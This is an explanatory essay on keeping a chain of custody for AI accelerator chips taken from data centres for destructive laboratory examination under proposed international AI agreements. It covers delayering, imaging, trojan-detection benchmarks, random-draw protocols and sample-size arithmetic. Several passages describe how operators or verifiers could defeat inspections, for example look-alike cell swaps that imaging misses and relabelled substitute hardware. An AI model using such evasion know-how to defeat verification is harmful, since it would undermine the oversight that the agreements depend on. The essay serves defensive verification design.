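# Chain of custody for AI chips sent to laboratories for destructive examination

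## Why inspectors would take an AI chip apart, and what custody must prove

A chain of custody is the documented, unbroken control of an item from its removal to the final result of its examination. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors keep such chains for the samples they send to laboratories. An inspector of AI data centres would need one too if she sent a few chips to a laboratory because she suspected that someone had altered them. The examination destroys the chip, so nobody can check it again afterwards, and the finding is only as reliable as the proof that the chip came from the data centre and did not change on the way.

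An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Its package holds one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and usually stacks of memory, which store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while the chip runs. The package is mounted on a circuit board, which is installed with others in a server. An alteration could be at any of these levels, and a laboratory that receives only the package cannot examine the board it came from. An alteration could also be small. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a series on hardware for AI agreements, relay a report that each Nvidia graphics processor carries 10 to 40 small control cores. Some of these run a system processor with access to everything on the chip.

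The operator owns or runs the chip, and the verifier, which may be a rival state or an international body, checks the operator's claims. Papers on verification often call the operator the prover. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put a state in both roles at once, so a state that writes a custody procedure to catch others should expect it to be applied to its own chips.

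### Why the silicon itself comes into question

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes several ways to check whether states keep to rules on large-scale AI. One relies on functions inside the accelerator chip, which would sign a certificate stating, for example, that a given model came from given code and data. In a stricter version, the chip would block any workload that broke the rules.

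The verifier then has to trust the operator's hardware instead of the operator's word. If someone has altered the circuit that signs the certificates, the verifier will keep receiving certificates that are worthless. Baker and colleagues think a verifier would have reason to worry. The designer and the manufacturer may be companies it does not trust, especially in an agreement between the United States and China, and the operator controls the room where the chips are kept. The record of such security features is also mixed at best. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Those look like ordinary design flaws, though, and taking chips apart is a poor way to find most of them. A laboratory is better suited to finding a chip that differs from the design its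 maker disclosed.

One of their examples shows why software tests may not be enough. A chip could contain a well-regarded open-source root of trust, the component used to verify the rest of the system, as a decoy with no working connection to the parts that do the computing. The decoy could presumably answer every query correctly, and only someone who traced the wiring would discover the problem. Firmware, the low-level code on the chip, poses a similar problem because software checks rely on it to report on itself. For firmware, Baker and colleagues suggest delayering, which means removing and imaging a die's layers one at a time, and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that starts the chip.

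Many agreements could do without destructive examination. The same paper also considers separate devices that record network traffic or power draw, as well as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. According to the paper, hardware checks are most needed where the chips come from untrusted suppliers and the operator runs them. A verifier that installs its own monitoring devices has simpler ways to secure them. But the operator then worries that the devices spy on it, so Baker and colleagues would let it tear down a random sample of them, which raises the same custody problem with the roles reversed.

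### The proposals to inspect chips physically

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a hypothetical treaty under which states declare their AI chips, each with a unique identifier, and keep certain design features intact. Inspectors would name a random sample of identifiers, often at short notice, and the operator would give them access to those chips to verify that nobody had tampered with them. Baker does not specify the test. His cost estimate, which deliberately assumes an enormous stock of chips, has inspectors examining 58,000 to 580,000 of them a year, which suggests on-site checks more than laboratory teardowns. He lists cameras, GPS devices and vehicle security for chips in transit, but these protect ordinary movement between declared sites, and his account of tampering inspections does not include taking chips to a laboratory.

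Baker and colleagues propose destructively examining a random sample of chips by delayering and scanning them and verifying their circuits, with oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or an addition. The laboratory would have to establish that the manufactured layout matches the layout the maker claims, and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed circuit design with nothing added. Both comparisons need a reference layout, meaning trusted design data or chip images to compare with the examined chip. If the verifier also distrusts the designer, it must check the claimed design for backdoors, because a chip can perfectly match a design that contains them. Baker and colleagues describe these hardware checks as technically ambitious and list matching a scanned layout to its design description as an unsolved research problem.

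Their account of delayering does not cover who takes the chip out of the server, who carries it or who opens it. One of their ideas for speeding up the work would make custody harder still. A laboratory could take as many copies of a chip as the chip has layers, expose a different layer in each, and scan them all at once. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so the finished picture would combine evidence from as many as 100 chips, each of which would need its own unbroken record.

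Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to add a guarantee processor to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or reacts to it. The processor would monitor the workload and certify that it obeyed the rules. To build trust in the processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. A guarantee processor is much easier to examine than a whole accelerator because it can be smaller and simpler, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne consider the accelerator's own die the most secure place for it, but putting it there shrinks this advantage because the laboratory would have to open the accelerator to reach it. They give their suggestion one line in a list of options and don't say how the selected chips would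 reach the scanner.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the volume on international security, come closest to a custody rule. They propose putting about one finished device in a thousand through extensive tests, and imaging at least some of those in detail to compare them with the expected design. They would send guarantee processors from each production line to different testing facilities at random, and use highly secure tamper-evident packaging for shipments between facilities. They do not say who closes the packaging, who inspects it on arrival, or what happens if it shows signs of tampering.

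Their packaging rule also concerns new devices, produced while representatives of each major bloc watch. For devices already in use, they propose random on-site inspections. A suspect accelerator in a working data centre is a harder case than a new one leaving the factory, because it may have spent years with the operator and processed its secrets. If an on-site inspection raises a suspicion that only a laboratory can settle, the production rules offer little help with getting the chip there securely.

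### The legal and diplomatic position

These are all proposals. Baker offered his treaty to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work for chips, and said that it was not a policy suggestion. Aarne and Petrie describe an international body that states would still have to create. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes among the work still to be done. Harack and colleagues assess whether states could verify several kinds of agreement. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

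The proposals date from 2023 to 2025, so they cannot establish whether, by the end of 2026, any treaty, law or pilot allows an inspector to take an accelerator away and have it destroyed. Until someone can point to a clause that grants inspectors the right to remove a chip from an operator's building, any custody procedure for AI chips has to assume that right.

### Four claims that the record has to support

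What a custody record must contain follows from the use that the parties will make of it. A laboratory report can support an accusation, or clear an operator, only if four things are true:

1. The inspectors took the right chip.
2. The laboratory received that same chip.
3. Nobody altered it on the way.
4. The reported result belongs to it.

This division is an inference from the purpose of the examination, and none of the proposals above includes it as a rule. Any one of the four claims can be false even if the other three are true.

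Inspectors can't easily be sure they have taken the right chip, because the operator controls the building. In Baker's procedure, the inspectors name an identifier and the operator provides access to the corresponding chip. An operator hiding altered chips could transfer their identifiers to unaltered chips before the inspectors arrive, and even a faultless custody record would then be for the wrong chip.

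Someone might swap chips in transit purely for profit, with no political motive. Accelerators of the same model look alike, and Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for a single Nvidia H100. A thief at a freight depot could keep the working accelerator and leave a dead one of the same model in the box. The laboratory might then clear the operator after examining a chip that had never been in the operator's data centre.

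A hostile verifier could alter the right chip in transit and then claim to have discovered the alteration. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on a die would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild very small structures. The verifier would also need time alone with the chip, but a state may well have both the tools and the time. An inspector could also damage a chip by accident. Petrie and Aarne consider defences that respond to tampering with a destructive voltage surge or a charge of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely on the chip's surface. If an inspector removed a device with such defences in the wrong way, it could be destroyed before it reached the laboratory, and the two sides would then argue about who had destroyed it and why.

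The last claim can fail inside the laboratory. The laboratory produces image files, and files from two chips of the same model look much the same. A dishonest laboratory working for the verifier could alter a chip and file its images under the number of the operator's sound chip. A technician could also file another chip's images under that number by mistake. In either case, the operator could not contest the result by having the chip examined again, because the first examination would have destroyed it.

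A custody record kept by only one side will convince few people outside that side, because a cheating operator gains from a false clearance and a hostile verifier gains from a false accusation.

### Why tracking and attestation do not replace custody

Baker and colleagues use the phrase "chain of custody" differently, to mean checking the locations and owners of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody can assemble large numbers of them into a secret data centre. Such a scheme can tolerate a few errors, since a handful of missing chips does not make a large cluster. Custody for the laboratory cannot, because if only one chip is sent and someone swaps it, the result is worthless.

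The means of tracking differ too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes physical inspection, in which inspectors count chips and install cameras, from location attestation, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers in known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location checks could help with export control by letting an owner show that its chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer. Neither method shows whether anyone opened a chip's box in transit. A chip in a shipping container has no power, so it cannot respond to a server, and a GPS device reports only the position of the vehicle it is fixed to. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because the inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe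 exist chiefly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres. Every chip that leaves for a laboratory therefore needs an agreed exception in the accounts.

Attestation in the wider sense means that a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware it is running. If an accelerator signed a fresh challenge in the server and another on arrival at the laboratory, the two signatures would be some evidence that the same chip made the trip. That evidence would be weak here, because the verifier ordered the examination out of doubt about the hardware that does the signing. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. A stolen key would also let a different chip sign in its place. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim that its version of this technology withstands sophisticated physical tampering.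 They also describe a common attack in which a well-timed voltage disturbance makes a chip accept firmware that it should reject. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. The chip can no longer sign anything once the laboratory starts taking it apart, beginning with decapsulation, the removal of the package material to expose the die.

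## What laboratory examination destroys and what it leaves

A laboratory can take a chip apart only once, so it begins with the tests that leave the chip whole. None of the proposals for AI agreements sets out the steps of the examination, but researchers in hardware reverse engineering, the recovery of circuits from finished chips, have described them in detail. They wrote for engineers, not inspectors, so the implications of each step for custody are inferences.

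### Tests on the closed chip

The laboratory first photographs the package and compares its markings with the record. This causes no damage, but it proves little about the chip inside. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of memory cards that all carried the same brand and product name. After acid dissolved the casings, the survey found that the chips inside differed widely.

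An ordinary X-ray image shows a little more. Silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays used at airport checkpoints, so according to Huang the image reveals the size of a die and the position of its connecting wires, but very little about the transistors. On an accelerator, it might still show a die or a memory stack that does not belong there. Another laboratory can repeat all of this work.

The laboratory runs electrical tests next, before it opens the package, because the chip may not work afterward. It checks the chip's outputs and measures its power draw and electromagnetic emissions. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend such tests as cheap and routine, but only as a complement to physical inspection. Electrical tests can miss a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture, because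 its trigger can be so rare that no realistic test will activate it.

Nobody can repeat these tests once the chip is in pieces, so the measurement logs are the only record of them. Switching the chip on also runs its firmware, which could rewrite the memory that stores it. A cautious laboratory would first copy that memory if it is accessible from outside.

### Opening the package and removing the layers

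Decapsulation is the first irreversible step. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 peer-reviewed papers on reverse engineering and reports that most packages are plastic and that laboratories usually dissolve them in acid. Some advanced packages hold several dies under one metal lid, which the laboratory mills away. Accelerators are closer to that kind because they hold dies and memory stacks in one package.

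Examination destroys the markings on the package but leaves the dies and perhaps pieces of the lid. After that, only the laboratory's notes and photographs connect the bare dies to the serial number that the inspectors wrote down. One item has also become several, and each needs its own label.

Laboratories often destroy a whole chip at this point by cutting it across all its layers. The cut face shows the material and thickness of each layer, which engineers use to decide how to strip the other copies. One suspect chip may therefore not be enough, unless the laboratory can learn the structure from a chip of the same model that is not under suspicion.

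Engineers delayer chips with liquid chemicals, polishing, ion beams or reactive gases. They have to keep the surface flat, because uneven removal can erase part of a layer before anyone has imaged it, and stop at the right depth, because going too far damages the layer below. Karadağ and colleagues conclude from earlier work that perfect results take several samples of the same chip, partly because preparation mistakes are irreversible.

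The laboratory can also start from the back and remove the plain silicon behind the transistors. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) attributes a growing preference for this approach to the rising number of metal layers and density of transistors. The approach also helps with custody, because a laboratory that needs only the transistor layer can leave the wiring on the other side in place. The chip no longer works, but a second laboratory could still examine most of its layers, whereas complete delayering would leave that laboratory with only images.

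A scanning electron microscope makes those images by sweeping an electron beam over the exposed surface. Each image covers a small patch, so the laboratory records a grid of overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles into a map of the layer, aligns the maps of successive layers, and traces the connections to recover a netlist (a list of the logic gates and the wires between them). According to Karadağ and colleagues, recognition software still generalises poorly from one chip to another, and people have to correct its output. The custody record should keep the raw tiles and the microscope settings because the stitched map and the netlist are interpretations that someone may want to redo.

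Imaging is slow. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 millimetres on each side, from two minutes at the quickest settings to almost 31 days at the slowest. An assumed die of 800 square millimetres has about 355 times that area, so imaging one layer of it on a single microscope would take between half a day and 30 years. The quick settings lose the detail that the examination needs. Multi-beam microscopes would be much faster.

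### Four chips and forty planted changes

Comparing a chip with its reference layout requires only the images, so it destroys nothing more. Puschner, Moos and colleagues provided the public benchmark for this comparison in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), and released the data as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the true design files. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process.

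Moos altered the design files because nobody could alter the finished silicon. His colleagues then searched for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where they were. He made ten changes to each chip's files, each replacing one cell with a different cell of the same size. Six changes affected standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations, and four affected filler cells, which only occupy space.

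The team took several thousand images of the lowest layers from the back and used software to compare them with the design cell by cell. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nanometre chip. On a chip with features that small, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The software also wrongly flagged 496 of more than 1.5 million cells. Tupe (2023), in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*, links these false alarms to the three larger generations, but Dorschel and colleagues' paper reports that 343 of them were on the 28 nanometre chip.

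A rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells was manageable here, but it would produce more than 300,000 false alarms on a die with a billion cells. Analysts would have to resolve them from the images, because the examination would have destroyed the chip.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They represented each cell by the positions of its vias, the vertical connections to the wiring above. To reduce noise, they combined 50 examples of each cell type wherever the chip had enough. The table compares their method with the original one for changes to functional cells only.

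| Generation | Found, original method | False alarms, original method | Found, via positions | False alarms, via positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The via method missed nothing, although bright specks in the 65 nanometre images caused many false alarms. But Moos had not chosen his replacements to look like the originals. When Dorschel and colleagues compared all same-width cells with different functions, they found pairs with identical via patterns in three of the four generations, including five pairs at 28 nanometres. Most were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. A sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish them, because their vias are in the same places.

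To demonstrate the danger, they changed the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core. At 28 nanometres, two such swaps let any program run with the highest privileges. They never manufactured the altered chip, so the result is based only on designs and existing images. Still, it suggests that the perfect score in the table is weak evidence of how well the examination would work against an adversary who picks cells that look alike.

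Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the cell types involved. At 28 nanometres there were nine, and excluding them made a test design only 0.013% larger. This helps with future chips, such as a guarantee processor for an agreement, but an inspector has to examine the accelerators already in a data centre as they are.

### How far this is from an accelerator

Karadağ and colleagues found that public research mostly covers processes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four of the papers deal with FinFETs, transistors with raised fins that entered production around 2012, and none deals with gate-all-around transistors, which followed around 2022. Current accelerators use FinFETs or something newer, so the newest transistors in the 2023 benchmark are at least one type behind theirs. Karadağ and colleagues state that nobody can properly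 verify current processes.

The survey may understate what the best laboratories can do. It covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and 39 papers did not disclose their process. The equipment costs millions, and much of the practical work is done in national security, where little is published. Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already reverse-engineers chips to investigate failures and fight patent cases, and Huang writes that electron microscopes can image even the latest transistors in detail. Laboratories can probably examine part of an accelerator closely today, but no one seems to have published a comparison of a complete advanced die against its layout with a known rate of misses.

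A secret method would not fill this gap very well, because the verifier would be asking the operator to accept a result on trust. Results from published methods are often hard to reproduce, too. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools and data that came with the papers in their survey, and could reproduce the key results from only seven.

### A different copy for each layer

Delayering a single chip takes a long time because the laboratory can't reach the fiftieth layer until it has removed and imaged the 49 above it. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer. For a design with 100 layers, that would use up 100 chips, worth $3 million at the paper's price for an H100. They add that several samples of each layer are necessary to remove noise. With three per layer, the laboratory would need 300 chips, worth $9 million, not counting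 those used for cross-sections or lost to accidents. It could save time by scanning only a known component, such as the security module, but it would still have to strip as many chips.

The combined picture describes a real chip only if all the copies are identical. That is a fair assumption for a change in the masks (the stencils from which a factory prints every chip of a design) if the factory used only one set, but a poor one for alterations to particular chips. Suppose that one chip in ten has an alteration confined to layer 40. The laboratory examines layer 40 in only one chip, so it has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the alteration, the same as if it had taken a single chip apart completely. The other 99 chips don't raise that chance, because the laboratory examines different layers in them.

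If the laboratory sees a strange connection in layer 40, it may not be able to follow it. The layers above it in that chip are gone, probably without detailed images, and the pictures of those layers come from other chips that may be sound. The layers underneath are still there. The method preserves more evidence than ordinary delayering only in that it leaves behind partly stripped chips, many with most of their layers intact. These chips are useful only if the laboratory has kept track of which chip supplied which layer.

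### Imaging that leaves the chip in one piece

Infrared light passes through silicon, so a modified consumer camera can photograph a chip's lowest metal layer from behind while the chip is still on its circuit board. Huang's images have pixels of roughly 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres. The camera can't resolve a logic gate made at 28 nanometres, which is about 0.8 micrometres tall, but it can image the whole die and show large features such as memory blocks. Huang proposes combining the images with self-tests that an attacker could cheat only by adding so much circuitry that the camera would detect it. The back of the silicon has to be exposed, which on an accelerator means first removing the cooler and any lid, so the method is more invasive there than on a phone chip.

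X-rays can resolve much finer detail. Ptychography reconstructs an image from the way X-rays scatter at many overlapping positions. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites a resolution of 14.6 nanometres on chips from a 22 nanometre process, and *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites 18.9 nanometres on chips from a 16 nanometre process. The best resolution mentioned in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) is 4 nanometres.

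These results come from synchrotrons, which are research machines the size of a building, and there are few in the world. The work on 16 nanometre chips required several hundred scan positions at each of a few thousand viewing angles, so imaging whole accelerator dies seems a long way off. Huang also points out that a dishonest courier could attack a chip on its way to a synchrotron or back, so an X-ray examination would need much the same chain of custody as a destructive one.

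Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology want to image chips without a synchrotron. They put a new detector on a modified electron microscope and imaged part of a 130 nanometre chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. Imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over ten hours, though they estimate that two hours would have been enough for similar quality. If that volume spans the six circuit layers they had left on the chip, a square millimetre would take around three years at the same pace, or more than seven months at the faster pace.

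They also had to thin the chip to a few micrometres. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) calls a closely related method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated, even though the chip stops working during preparation. For a chain of custody, being able to repeat the measurement is more useful than keeping the chip working. Nobody intends to put a suspect chip back into service, and a thinned chip that a second laboratory can scan again is far better evidence than images alone.

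For now, these methods can only precede destructive examination. Infrared imaging could help choose which chips to examine more closely, and X-rays could preserve a small suspicious region for others to examine. Power measurements do not locate or image a change, and a dormant trojan may not affect them.

### What the laboratory learns beyond its task

The operator has reason to worry that the laboratory could extract other information from the chip. The stacked memory loses its contents without power, so a model's weights should normally be gone when the chip arrives, but keys and firmware in permanent storage remain. Karadağ and colleagues cite researchers who extracted secret keys from FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip, by measuring power or using optical attacks. Accelerators are different devices, but a state laboratory could try similar methods on them.

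Examining a chip's firmware could also expose other chips to attack. Baker and colleagues explain that manufacturers often burn a chip's startup code permanently into it, so no update can fix a flaw in that code. A laboratory that read the code to look for tampering might find a flaw in every accelerator of that model, including those in the operator's other data centres. If the laboratory answered to a rival state, it would have little reason to report the flaw.

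The chip's design usually belongs to the vendor, who may not be a party to the agreement. Images detailed enough to reveal an altered circuit are also detailed enough to help someone copy the design. Baker and colleagues note that much of the leading AI chip designers' intellectual property has reportedly been stolen already, which may reduce the harm but is unlikely to reassure vendors. The images are often the only evidence left after the examination, so a later reviewer needs the same files that the vendor would most like deleted.

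An operator will want to wipe the chip before it leaves the building. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a broader rule that all confidential data, even if encrypted, stay inside the monitored facility. Sending out a chip that still held customer keys would break that rule.

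Wiping a chip to protect the operator's secrets could also erase malicious firmware, because both are stored in the same kind of memory. Afterwards, nobody could tell whether the operator had only protected its keys or had also erased an altered program. Wiping doesn't reliably protect the secrets, because a chip could falsely report that it had erased them. A wipe would also leave permanent start-up code in place.

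Revoking the keys is a better first step, since it makes them useless for new signatures and leaves the memory unchanged. Baker and colleagues describe revocation as a common function of cryptographic systems, though they discuss it for a different purpose. Revocation may not protect previously recorded data that an extracted key could still decrypt. If erasure is unavoidable, the two sides could first copy the firmware together and agree on which regions to erase. They would have to make the copy without relying on the suspect chip.

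### Whether inspection can make a chip trustworthy

Cankaya's working paper lists any information-processing chip as "always untrusted, even if inspected" unless the party relying on it had it made and assembled domestically. Cankaya reasons that nobody can prove a chip has no hidden changes. Some trojans alter only the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and add no gates or wires. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

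Doping changes are slightly easier to detect than the example suggests. Dorschel and colleagues cite work that made doping differences visible in an electron microscope, though they expect this to be costly and difficult over a whole die. Their own look-alike cells support Cankaya's argument more strongly than the doping example does, because the ordinary imaging a laboratory would probably use did not reveal the changes.

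Cankaya argues that a state that wants to cheat secretly is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. Inspectors who take random samples need to catch it only once. Cankaya applies this reasoning to records of computing work, but it also applies to chips if cheating requires altering thousands of them, since even a modest sample would probably include some of the altered ones.

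The reply holds only if the laboratory can detect the alteration. If its methods cannot reveal a change, destroying more chips will not help. Sampling can therefore discourage added circuits, substituted dies and crude changes to firmware, but a patient state with influence over the factory may be able to make changes that the laboratory would miss. For this reason, a laboratory can support a finding that a chip has been altered much more firmly than a finding that it is sound. A clean report would not be enough to justify relying on the chip's certificates under an agreement.

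Cankaya instead proposes watching the data centre's network traffic and having each side check the results on its own processors. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters and one-way links. If these needed destructive inspection, Cankaya would make them easy to swap out, so that inspectors could take one to a laboratory at very short notice. The chain of custody would then have to protect an optical part, which is much easier to examine than an accelerator but no harder to replace with a substitute in transit.

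## Choosing the chips and fixing their identity

The chain of custody starts with choosing which chip to take. An operator who can predict the choice can make sure a sound chip is taken, and the later seals and signatures will then protect the wrong chip. Leaving the choice entirely to the verifier is also risky, because the verifier could pick a chip that its own agents had tampered with, or one whose stored secrets it wanted.

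A verifier may have good reason to suspect a particular chip, for instance because it gave odd results in a test. An agreement could let inspectors select that chip for examination, but the result would be evidence about that chip alone. To draw conclusions about the thousands of others in the building, the inspectors need a random sample, and the operator has to believe it was random.

### A draw that neither side controls

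Baker's treaty sketch has inspectors name a random sample of chips. So does Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal under which chips would log traces of the AI training they perform. Both leave the drawing to the inspectors, so the operator has to take its fairness on trust. Cryptographers have a standard way around this, in which each side commits to a random number before it sees the other's. Applied to chips, which is an inference and not a published procedure, it would work like this:

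1. The operator hands over a numbered list of its chips and both sides sign it, so nobody can reorder it later.
2. Each side picks a random number on its own equipment and keeps it secret.
3. Each side gives the other a hash of its number. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into the number or match with a different one.
4. When both sides hold the other's fingerprint, they reveal their numbers and check them against the fingerprints.
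5. They add the numbers, and a rule agreed beforehand turns the total into positions on the list.

Suppose the list has 100,000 chips, the operator's number is 61,207 and the verifier's is 84,950. The total is 146,157, so the inspectors subtract 100,000 and take the chip at position 46,157. For a larger sample, they would use the total as the starting value for a public program that generates as many positions as they need. As long as one side picked its number at random and kept it secret, the other could not have steered the outcome. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer, because a computer can hash all 100,000 possibilities in a moment and see which one matches the fingerprint.

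An operator could submit a copy of the verifier's fingerprint as its own, wait for the verifier to reveal its number, and then repeat that number. The two numbers would then always add up to an even total, so the operator could put its altered chips at odd positions on the list. To prevent this, each side can hash its name together with its number, which makes a copied fingerprint fail the check.

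The party that reveals its number last learns the result of the draw before the other party does. An operator who saw that the draw had selected an altered chip could report a computer failure and ask for another draw. It is safer for the operator to reveal first, and for the rules to treat a failure to reveal as a refusal of the inspection. Shavit similarly treats refusals in general as an indication of guilt. A verifier that fails to reveal its number should forfeit the visit.

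The draw can only pick chips on the list. Baker would have inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and check the building's layout for hidden rooms. He also suggests that data centres keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, since an operator could otherwise claim it had just shipped out the chip the inspectors wanted. An operator could also claim that the chip had broken and been discarded, so it would make sense to have operators keep broken chips until after the next draw.

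### How many chips to draw

Suppose the operator has N chips and M of them are altered. A chip drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − M/N, so the chance that all n chips in a sample are sound is about (1 − M/N)ⁿ. If the inspectors want to draw at least one altered chip with probability p, that chance must be no greater than 1 − p. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

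which the inspectors round up. For 100,000 chips and p = 90%, if 1% of the chips are altered, the formula gives ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 = 229.1, so they need 230 chips. If 10% are altered, it gives 21.9, so 22 chips are enough. At $30,000 per chip, the first sample costs $6.9 million and the second $660,000.

The size of the stock hardly matters. With a million chips and 1% of them altered, the required sample is still 230 chips. The formula slightly overstates the number needed because it treats each chip as if it went back on the list before the next draw. An exact calculation for the 1% case gives 229.

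When only a few chips are altered, the formula greatly overestimates the sample needed. For a single altered chip among 100,000, it gives more than 230,000 chips, when the correct number is 90,000. No one would destroy even 90,000 accelerators. Yet compromising one device might be enough to steal a powerful model from protected hardware, as Aarne and Petrie note. Random sampling is therefore a check on large-scale cheating. Baker notes that it suffices when a violation involves many items in a stock that is not vastly larger.

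Aarne and Petrie instead start with the share of new devices to test, which they set at about one in a thousand. They calculate that this would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (In a footnote, they mislabel the formula as the chance that no compromised device enters the sample, but it gives the chance that at least one does.) In a production run of 100,000, their rule means testing about 100 devices. Raising the chance to 90% would take the 230 calculated above. If the laboratory imaged only one in ten of the sampled devices, as their rule would allow, it would have about a 10% chance of imaging a device from the compromised batch.

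These figures hold only if the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it does so 90% of the time, each chip drawn has a 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%, chance of producing a detection, and the sample has to grow to ln 0.1 / ln 0.991 = 254.7, or 255 chips. Shavit's sampling formula contains a similar correction for the chance that a chip used in a forbidden training run logged no trace of it. The correction is valid only if the misses are random, so it does not help with changes the laboratory cannot see at all.

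A larger sample also produces more false alarms. A laboratory that wrongly flagged one sound chip in a hundred would have about a 90% chance of flagging at least one chip in a sample of 230, even if the operator had altered none of them. The inspectors would therefore need a way to confirm a finding before they accused anyone.

How inspectors spread the sample also matters. Taking whole servers would be convenient, but many hold eight accelerators, so 230 chips would come from only 29 servers. If the altered chips fill 1% of the servers completely, the chance of taking one of those servers is only 25%. Visiting a single site is worse. Suppose the 100,000 chips are divided equally among ten data centres and all 1,000 altered ones are in the same building. Inspectors who draw all 230 chips from one randomly chosen site have about a 10% chance of finding an altered chip. If they draw 23 from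 each site instead, the chance is 91%. Shavit describes the same difficulty with several owners, who could each contribute a small share of their chips to a forbidden project, and suggests sampling from all of them as if they were one large owner.

### Swapping a chip after the draw

Once the sample is drawn, the operator also knows which chips to hide. If 1% of the stock is altered, a sample of 230 contains two or three altered chips on average. An operator with a few minutes alone in the server room could replace the altered chips with sound ones for less than $100,000. Drawing ten times as many chips doesn't prevent this, because the operator would still need only about 23 spares.

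The formula gives the same result. The relevant fraction is the share of drawn chips that are altered and still reach the laboratory. If the operator swaps half of the altered chips, the sample must grow from 255 to 511, which is expensive but possible. If it swaps all of them, the fraction is zero, the logarithm in the denominator is zero, and no sample is large enough.

A recent criminal case suggests that a substitution can take very little equipment. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people over the export of AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The indictment alleges that the group put non-working replicas in warehouses to stand in for servers that had already left, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).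 Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them, then repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed this, Fortune (2026) reports. One of the three, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

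The officials in that case wanted to know whether the servers were still there and did not plan to open any chips. Any test that required the replicas to run would have exposed them. Someone trying to fool a laboratory would use a working chip of the same model, which is much harder to spot.

The best defence is to leave no time for a swap. Inspectors should already be in the building, with the exits under watch, when the two sides reveal their numbers. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, and that both sides monitor the portals through which equipment enters and leaves. They rate portal monitoring as highly feasible within two years. It would not stop an operator from swapping in sound chips already inside the building, so spare chips need to be on the list as well.

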